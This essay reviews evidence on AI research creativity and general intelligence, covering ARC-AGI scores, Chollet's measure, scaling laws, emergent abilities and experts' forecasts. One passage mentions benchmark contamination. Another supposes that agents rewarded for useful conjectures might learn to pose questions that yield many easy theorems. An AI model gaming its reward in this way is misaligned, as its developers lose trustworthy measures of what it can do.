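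*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of research proposals, gave six language models the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. It collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with the papers researchers in those areas published in 2026. The human papers overlapped with one another by 10.5% to 13.9%, on a measure that gives more credit for rarer similarities. On average, the models' proposals covered the human papers' ideas only 18% as well as other human papers did. The proposals matched the human papers much more often on the problem and the reason for studying it than on how to tackle it.

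A truly original question would score zero on this measure, since no human paper would share it. Zhong and colleagues therefore also asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper got the worst reviews, so most of them were probably not neglected opportunities. But the experts may share their field's blind spots, and several of the models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

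Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, to propose mathematical conjectures. Each agent started from a published paper. Some agents could choose their own method, while others first built a graph of related theorems and recorded what changed from one theorem to the next. Given a theorem about relabelling positions in the game Wythoff Nim, an unguided agent proposed a variation within the same game, while the agent with the graph proposed that the result holds for a family of such games.

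A mathematician compared 12 pairs of conjectures based on 12 of their own papers, and preferred the graph's conjecture in eight. AI judges thought the graph's conjectures more significant but less plausible. The sample is small, and both conjectures in every pair came from AI, so the result shows how to get better questions from a model but not how those questions compare with a mathematician's.

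A model also needs to determine whether anyone has already answered its question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 40 questions from newly accepted papers. The model correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but its ordinary answers made them sound partly answered and stated plainly that they were unstudied only 8% of the time. Building each answer from the model's own judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited raised that figure to 95%. For these questions at least, the model could recognise what was new but usually failed to report it clearly.

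None of these studies compares questions generated by the strongest current models with those of leading researchers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but it tested how well models and 24 human experts designed experiments for the same fixed problems.

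## Whether narrow AI can be extended to general intelligence

Choosing a research problem is one of several abilities that AI systems so far have only in part. Engineers could try to supply what is missing one ability at a time. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expected something like this in 2005. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote his prediction that narrow AI "will continue to become less narrow" as engineers improve and combine their methods. Many critics think this process would never produce general intelligence.

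### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attributed the optimism about AI to the "first-step fallacy", his name for assuming that an early success lies on a path that continues all the way to the goal. Dreyfus later compared people who make this mistake to someone who climbs a hill and expects to reach the sky by carrying on. The mistake is easy to make because each step does bring the climber nearer to the sky.

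The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell put the same assumption first in a 2021 list of four recurring fallacies in AI. Another is that tasks easy for people will be easy for machines.

These warnings show that one argument for success is bad, but the attempt could still succeed. The Wright brothers' first powered flight lasted twelve seconds. Someone who inferred from it that aeroplanes would soon cross the Atlantic would have reached a correct conclusion by committing the fallacy.

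In Mind Matters' *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance*, Larson gives a reason to expect that narrow AI cannot be extended to general intelligence. He argues that engineers always begin by representing a problem in a form that a computer can handle, such as a tree of chess moves, and then specify a finite series of steps to perform on it. He thinks this confines the system to that problem. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts. Larson calls language models "wide" AI and considers them a real advance, but he thinks their width comes from the amount of text they learn from, and that they are confined in the same way.

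A tree of chess moves can represent only chess, though, while text can represent almost anything, including chess, draughts, a contract or the code for a new program. Every computer program also needs a representation and a series of steps, so if these alone prevented generality, no computer could ever be general. Yet Larson accepts that general AI may be possible.

He also wrote in September 2025 that the disappointing release of GPT-5 had shown the limits of making language models bigger. That claim was easy to test over the following year, and the results went against it.

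### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made the most developed case against extension in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and counts only the second as intelligence. The two go together in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. In the 1970s many researchers therefore expected a program to need planning, learning and other general abilities to win at chess. Deep Blue won without most of them. Chollet concludes that general abilities can lead to skill at chess, but "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

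Chollet says developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge of the task or by adding training data. For example, a program could store every situation it meets in a video game along with a good move, then handle a new situation by finding the most similar one and copying its move. With unlimited practice it could master any such game, but it would be no better at anything else. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which practised the game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

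Chollet turns this into a formula. Leaving out some averaging and weighting, a system's intelligence on one task is

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts. Let H(S) be the length of the shortest program S that solves the task, and H(S | system) the length still needed by someone who already has the system. Then

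priors = [H(S) − H(S | system)] / H(S)

If the solution takes 1,000 bits, but only 900 for someone who already has the system, the priors are 0.1. Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during practice, measured on the same scale. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again when it is repeated. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is missing from the simplest program that handles the practice examples.

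Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both have priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4 and the second needs 1.9. Dividing generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the first and 0.5/2 = 0.25 for the second, which learns more slowly. By this measure, adding a thousand skills to a system would not make it more intelligent if each skill required as much new data as the last.

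Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because finding the shortest program for a task is uncomputable, as is Solomonoff's method of prediction. Chollet also says that his definition is meant to be useful and is not the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. For example, the formula leaves out the knowledge of a retired engineer who learns slowly but knows how to fix most bridges.

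### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to approximate his measure. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured input and output grids. In one puzzle, every input grid contains a red shape and a blue shape, and in every output grid the red shape has slid towards the blue one until they touch. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to draw the output, choosing its size and the colour of every cell, and the answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

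Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers does not help. To keep prior knowledge equal, the puzzles avoid words and cultural symbols and rely only on knowledge that psychologists think people have from infancy, such as how to count a few things, and that objects persist and agents pursue goals.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people take an average of about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second.

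ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules, the purpose of the controls or how to win. The score for a level depends on the number of actions the AI takes, *a*, compared with a typical successful human's number, *h*:

level score = (h/a)²

If people need ten actions to finish a level and the AI needs twenty, the AI scores 25% on that level. An AI can score slightly more than 100% on a level by using fewer actions than people, but its total for a game cannot exceed 100%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an AI that finishes only the first, as efficiently as people do, scores 1/15, or about 7%.

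The table gives the first and latest AI scores on each version. The human averages and the launch scores for the second version come from ARC Prize (2025). The latest AI scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which includes scores up to 20 November 2026.

| Version | Early AI score | Best AI score, November 2026 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% | 64.2% on average |
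| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 4% (preview of OpenAI's o3) | 95.8% | 60% on average |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% | at least two of ten testers finished each game |

Progress on the first version was slow until late 2024. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and language models did much worse, with GPT-4o scoring only 5% in 2024. Then o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% at about $26 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 per puzzle. Chollet estimated that a person would solve each puzzle for about $5.

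Costs then fell quickly on the harder second version. ARC Prize had spent about $17 per puzzle on human testers, mostly to get them to turn up. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that by the end of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was solving 52.9% of the puzzles for $1.90 each. The post also questions which puzzles the 60% human average covers, so it is unclear when AI overtook the average person, though current scores are so far above 60% that this hardly matters now.

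The third version took eight months. In the spring of 2026 the leading models scored below 1%, meaning they rarely finished even the first levels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model it is named after scored 30.2% two weeks later. GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September.

### Whether developers bought the scores

A high score counts against Chollet's argument only if developers did not get it by training on large amounts of data for the task. On the first two versions of ARC, high scores came partly from such training. OpenAI trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 named the right colours in a puzzle that showed them only as numbers. Its instructions did not explain which number meant which colour, so its training data probably included many ARC puzzles. Developers can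 also have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times over.

The designers of the third version tried to prevent this. They released only 25 games and deliberately made the private ones different and harder. They also refuse official scores to systems that use a harness built for these games. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory and tools. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

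Even a general-purpose harness makes a large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own system, which also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to all customers and were not developed for the test. That seems right, because a person playing the games also remembers their reasoning between moves.

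Astra was also efficient in the sense that matters most to Chollet, taking fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it won. People remain cheaper, though. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while testers received about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for finishing it.

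Counting actions measures experience within a game but leaves out what the model learned beforehand. Chollet's formula counts only prior knowledge that helps with the task, so what Astra learned about subjects such as history and cookery would barely lower its score, even if its priors are enormous. The result would be much less impressive if OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, and outsiders cannot rule this out. If OpenAI did not, Astra acquired unfamiliar skills at least as efficiently as people, and it would score highly on these tasks by Chollet's own measure.

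ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. One reason is that the games are not open-ended.

### Broad training first

Companies trained large language models broadly on text first and in special skills such as programming later, which does not fit Kurzweil's picture of narrow systems gradually widening. The same model can translate a letter and explain a chess opening, and nobody made it by joining a translation program to a chess program. An objection to assembling general intelligence from narrow parts therefore does not apply to most of the systems that people now argue about.

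Larson answers that "Broader imitation is not deeper generality". *ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim that is easier to check. It says that current models can automate work in a field only if they have learned enough about the field and there is an exact test of whether an answer is right. Programming meets both conditions. The paper adds that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way, and concludes that models "remain bound to task-specific training".

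The comparison with people overstates how general human intelligence is. Chollet himself noted in 2019 that people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points, a task that resembles finding their way on foot. When asked for the longest route through the same points, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. Human reasoning also works best on the kinds of problem that evolution and practice have prepared it for.

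The claim about models looked strong when the report appeared, because models were failing at games that required no special knowledge. Their later success weakens it. Either they can now reason about things they have learned little about, or their developers found enough similar material to train them on. The condition about exact tests has held up better. An ARC game has a definite win, so developers can reward a model for winning. A new research question or a new style of painting is harder to score, so success at the games is only weak evidence about such tasks.

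### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is one scale on which machines can be near to or far from general intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. Kurzweil's prediction and the reply that narrow AI is no nearer to general intelligence both assume that there is such a scale.

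In an invented example, system A scores 90 for writing and 20 for handling objects, and system B scores 50 and 70. If both abilities count equally, B averages 60 and A averages 55. If writing counts for 70% of the total, A averages 69 and B averages 56. Neither weighting is more correct, and a real comparison would involve thousands of abilities.

They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence can be far better than people at some things and worse at others, and it can combine insight with mistakes that few people would make. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who expects AI to surpass people in many ways without ever passing through a stage where it resembles an ordinary human.

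Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for anyone to notice. Some critics conclude that the classifier never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which no one takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a brilliant result on one kind of test, such as an IQ test or the ARC games, does not show that a system is good at other things.

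Mitchell now holds a related view. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack good ways to measure it. She wants them to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since these subjects, like AI, cannot explain how they reached an answer. As a warning, she cites a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was watching its questioners, who unknowingly relaxed when it reached the right number.

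The argument against a single scale is convincing, but progress is still meaningful without one. A new model that is at least as good as its predecessor at everything and better at some things is more capable under any weighting. Researchers can also combine many benchmarks into one useful summary, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of everything. The strict definition of general intelligence needs no weighting, because a system fails it if there is even one task that people can do and the system cannot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call that standard unfairly centred on humans, and it may be for judging a mind's worth, but it is the right standard for judging whether machines could take over all human intellectual work.

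### Uneven performance

Chollet proposed in 2024 that general AI will have arrived when nobody can devise a task that is easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that Google researchers published in November 2026, shows that this has not yet happened. The questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right every time, including when someone changed its details slightly.

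Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering correctly each time would be right five times in a row only 86% of the time, so a lower consistency score need not mean that the model lacks the ability altogether. The choice of questions also makes the models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. It attributes 53% of them to misperceiving something visible and only 5% to abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, most of them usually failed for the same reason. Chilson and Schwitzgebel had named everyday scenes as a weak point nine months earlier.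 The results also fit well with Mitchell's argument that it is a fallacy to assume tasks that are easy for people are easy for AI.

Models appear to do better than people at some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) asked about the positions of objects in space. When judging whether things lay within a certain distance, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra was right 85.6% of the time. The gap is only approximate because the people and the model answered different selections of questions. Models also differ from one another. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), Astra was best or joint best at 14 of 21 visual abilities, but it was worse at perceiving colour than Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max.

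Paid work tests a wider range of abilities. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured the share they completed at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Such a rise in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with Larson's view that the approach had reached a dead end. Yet Astra, which wins nearly every ARC game in fewer moves than most people, still falls short of a professional on about four projects in five.

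Lapses on easy steps could explain much of that contrast. Suppose a project takes 50 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 93% of the time will complete about 3% of such projects, while one that does so 98% of the time will complete 36%. A modest gain in reliability could therefore produce most of the improvement on the index, without any new kind of ability. Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, but an agent that misreads a drawing may misread it again when it checks its work.

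## Why many machine learning researchers expect scaling to close the gap

If a modest gain in reliability can turn a failing agent into a useful one, better models may remove many of the remaining lapses. Many machine learning researchers expect scaling, which means using more parameters, data and computation, to bring creativity as well. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model's prediction error falls predictably as its developers scale it up.
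2. As the error fell, models gained abilities that nobody had programmed.
3. In the history of AI, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge.
4. Creativity is another ability, so further scaling should produce it.

The evidence about the past is strong. The conclusion depends on whether creativity resembles the abilities that scaling has already produced.

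### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the error of language models fell along smooth curves as they added parameters, data and computation. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

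L is the loss, the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95. N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

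The table applies the formula to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to an imaginary model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and text. The figures are rounded.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

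Gopher and Chinchilla took similar amounts of computation to train, but Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Chinchilla did better on most of DeepMind's tests, as the formula predicts. Kaplan's earlier curves had implied that most of any extra computation should go towards adding parameters, so these laws summarise experiments, and later experiments can correct them.

Computation grows roughly with N × D, so training the imaginary model takes a hundred times as much as training Chinchilla. The increase halves the avoidable part of the loss, from about 0.25 to 0.12, but the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the right token rises only from 14% to 16%.

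How much further scaling can reduce the loss is unclear. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to the same experiments in 2024, they put E at 1.82, which lowers the estimate of Chinchilla's avoidable loss from 0.25 to about 0.16. Text is also running short. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people have published about 300 trillion usable tokens, and that developers would exhaust them between 2026 and 2032.

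### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers usually start by building what they know about a problem into their systems. This helps for a while, then progress stalls, and eventually someone overtakes them with search or learning on faster computers.

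Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search beat programs built around human strategy, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Cyc, with its 30 million hand-written rules, is another example of a system built on human knowledge that fell behind more general methods. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same year that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere, for example into designing convolutional networks.

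All of Sutton's examples had a clear measure of success, such as whether a chess program won or a transcript matched the recording. This is a bigger difficulty for the argument about creativity, because the examples provide little evidence about tasks that nobody knows how to score. Sutton also wanted agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and was not recommending training on ever more human text.

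### From lower error to a particular ability

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, yet it could add two three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time. This is plausibly because a model that can add is better at predicting the ends of sums. But the loss is an average over all text, so it gives almost no information about a rare ability.

Suppose that one token in a million depends on some ability, and that a model with the ability gives that token a probability of 90% instead of 10%. The loss on that token falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, which lowers the average loss by 0.0000022. The hundredfold increase in computation described above lowered the average loss by more than 50,000 times as much. A developer could therefore forecast the next model's loss almost perfectly without knowing whether it will have the ability.

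Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 how a smooth curve could arise from many separate skills. They assume that models learn skills in order of how often text calls for them. If the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), then the loss that remains after a model has learned n skills is proportional to

Σ k^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α / α

where the sum covers every skill with k greater than n. This has the same form as the terms in Hoffmann's formula. A model could acquire each skill abruptly, and the total would still fall smoothly because there are so many of them.

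If this theory is right, models will eventually learn rare skills as they scale, but possibly very late. With α = 0.34, a skill a thousand times further down the list is useful about 10,000 times less often. The skill of replacing a basic assumption may be especially far down. Chemists publish ideas like Kekulé's ring but seldom the false starts and daydreams that precede them, so text offers few chances to learn the process.

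Lower prediction error can even make a model worse at some tasks. In 2021 Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked language models 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. These models were better at predicting what people write, including the misconceptions. Developers have since reduced this problem with further training, but only because they could identify which answers were false.

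### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported in 2022 that many abilities, which they called emergent, are absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. On some arithmetic tasks, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. If Wei and colleagues are right, the absence of an ability in present models does not rule it out in future ones, though nobody can predict whether it will appear.

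Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all ten are right:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When an arithmetic test gives credit only for fully correct answers, steady progress on single digits looks like a sudden leap. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that the leap became a gradual rise when GPT-3 models received partial credit. The paper also found that over 92% of the reported leaps in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which can produce this effect.

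Scoring does not explain every leap in performance. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that, even with smoother scores, performance on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until a model's loss fell below a threshold. A user who needs a correct ten-digit number is also not helped by nine correct digits, so the leap is real for that user.

Partial credit makes an ability easier to forecast, but only if someone can recognize partial success. Counting the correct digits in an answer is easy, but it is much harder to judge whether Lorentz's idea that moving objects shrink was halfway to relativity or a step in another direction. Models have not yet produced a theory like relativity, but we can't tell from this whether they are close to doing so or nowhere near.

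### What scaling includes now

Since 2024 developers have scaled reinforcement learning and reasoning time, besides prediction. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in September 2024, to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to reason about each question.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published details of a similar method in January 2025. It took a model trained on prediction and rewarded it for correct answers to problems that a program could check. The resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on a mathematics competition for American high school students from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training it began to write longer solutions and go back over its steps, although nobody had given it examples of this.

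Developers also run several agents on one job. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent divides a question and assigns the parts to other agents. The system did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's own test and used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

Hoffmann's formula does not cover reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, and people draw opposite lessons from them. Supporters of scaling point out that both are general methods that improve with more computation, as Sutton's essay would lead them to expect. Critics can answer that larger predictors were not enough and that somebody had to supply another idea. Both descriptions are accurate. If closing the next gap also takes a new idea, how long that idea takes to find will matter more than whether people call the result "scaling".

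### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, the index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores for each model.

Such an index has to estimate how able each model is and how hard each test is at the same time. For a related index of mathematics, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the probability that model i answers question j correctly as

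P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The units are arbitrary. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

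The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's trend line gives 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, the top of that range.

Part of the excess over the trend may come from changes to the scale. The trend uses data from 1 September, and scores change as new results come in. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166 in October. Progress also differs by subject. When GPT-6 Astra led the overall index, it scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

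The index shows that progress has not slowed, but it plots scores against time rather than computation, so it cannot separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. It also cannot measure abilities that no benchmark tests.

### Tasks without an automatic check

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found that since reasoning models arrived, progress on three of four measures has been roughly two to three times as fast as before. Those three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The fourth measure, which gives models unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though there was little early data for comparison.

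Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that present models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career.

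Experiments on transfer have had more mixed results. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models trained for mathematical reasoning and found that most improved little outside mathematics. But in a controlled comparison, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone carried over well to other subjects, while training a model to copy worked solutions often damaged its other abilities. The other subjects also had set answers, so this is evidence of transfer only between tasks whose answers can be checked.

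Ordinary office work is closer to the case in dispute. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. They concluded that AI could "not yet" automate the organisation's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the index and four others, and none met the standard for an employee. A model can therefore lead the index and still fall short on work that people have to judge. These results do not rule out improvement on such work, since earlier models may have done much worse.

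Developers can replace the missing check with another model that grades answers. In *IntelliAsk*, such a learned reward improved the reviewing questions, though not to the level of human reviewers. A grader also passes on its own mistakes. Tutone and colleagues, for example, found that theirs preferred detail to novelty.

Another possibility is to score a question by the results it leads to. A mathematical conjecture is valuable partly because attempts to prove it lead to other theorems, and programs can check theorems. A developer could let agents work on thousands of conjectures and reward the ones that turned out to be useful. This would be expensive, and agents might learn to pose questions that generate many easy theorems. It would also be much slower in biology, where each answer may take months of laboratory work.

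Scaling might also close the gap indirectly, by producing models that help researchers find a missing idea without being fully creative themselves. After an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that this includes making AI better at making AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic that month. According to Globaia's summary, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times during the assessment.

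### What researchers expect

In early 2025, most AI researchers did not accept the simplest form of the argument, that scaling up current approaches will produce general intelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76% of those who answered thought this was unlikely or very unlikely. Much of the progress from reinforcement learning came later, and the answers depend on what people counted as a current approach.

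The heads of the leading laboratories are more confident. Altman wrote in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote a year later that AI more capable than Nobel prizewinners in most fields might be one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. In February 2026 he told Patel that his main remaining doubt, even over a longer period, was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or making a basic scientific discovery. He was almost certain that models would master these too, because he already saw gains carrying over from checkable tasks. Both men run companies that need investors to believe in this future, but they also see unreleased models.

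Yann LeCun, who helped to invent convolutional networks, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in March 2025 that reaching human-level AI just by scaling them up was "not going to happen". He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions, and he left Meta later that year to build them. One of his arguments is that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as there is in the text used to train a large language model. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly two megabytes a second, which makes about 10¹⁴ bytes. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that much text.

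The comparison shows how little of a child's experience is text, but it does not show that the visual data is necessary. Much of that data repeats what the child saw a moment before, and children born blind also grow up to be generally intelligent.

Sutton does not think his bitter lesson favours language models. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that they mimic people and that predicting the next token is not a real goal because it changes nothing in the world. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake them. Reinforcement learning has since given language models something closer to goals, but their parameters normally stay fixed while people use them. Sutton and Deutsch both think an idea is missing, but their remedies are nearly opposite, since Deutsch thinks that training towards a reward leads away from general intelligence.

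Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that general intelligence cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale, because they are static function approximators that cannot reorganise their own structure. But a universal Turing machine also has fixed instructions, and it can run any program because it has a tape to write on. An agent that writes notes and code for itself can use them in a similar way. Fixed parameters may therefore make learning inefficient without making general intelligence impossible.

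Hassabis, now the chair of Google DeepMind, shares some of the optimism and some of the doubts. In January 2025 he said general AI was "probably three to five years away" (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*). His list of missing abilities then included reasoning, planning over several levels, long-term memory, consistency and inventing hypotheses. A year later he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that by the autumn of 2026 Hassabis expected general AI within two to three years. His forecasts have stayed close to the end of the decade while many others have moved.

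In September 2026 he and two colleagues launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. The institute's opening essay says of the remaining failures on basic tasks, "we expect those gaps to be closed soon" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). One of the colleagues, Shane Legg, said it was still too early to declare that AGI had arrived.

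Hassabis spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 3 December 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese transcript, he said general AI was perhaps only a few years away and named two main gaps. One is consistency, since systems that excel at very hard tasks still fail at basic ones. The other is originality, and he said that posing the Riemann hypothesis is often much harder than proving it.

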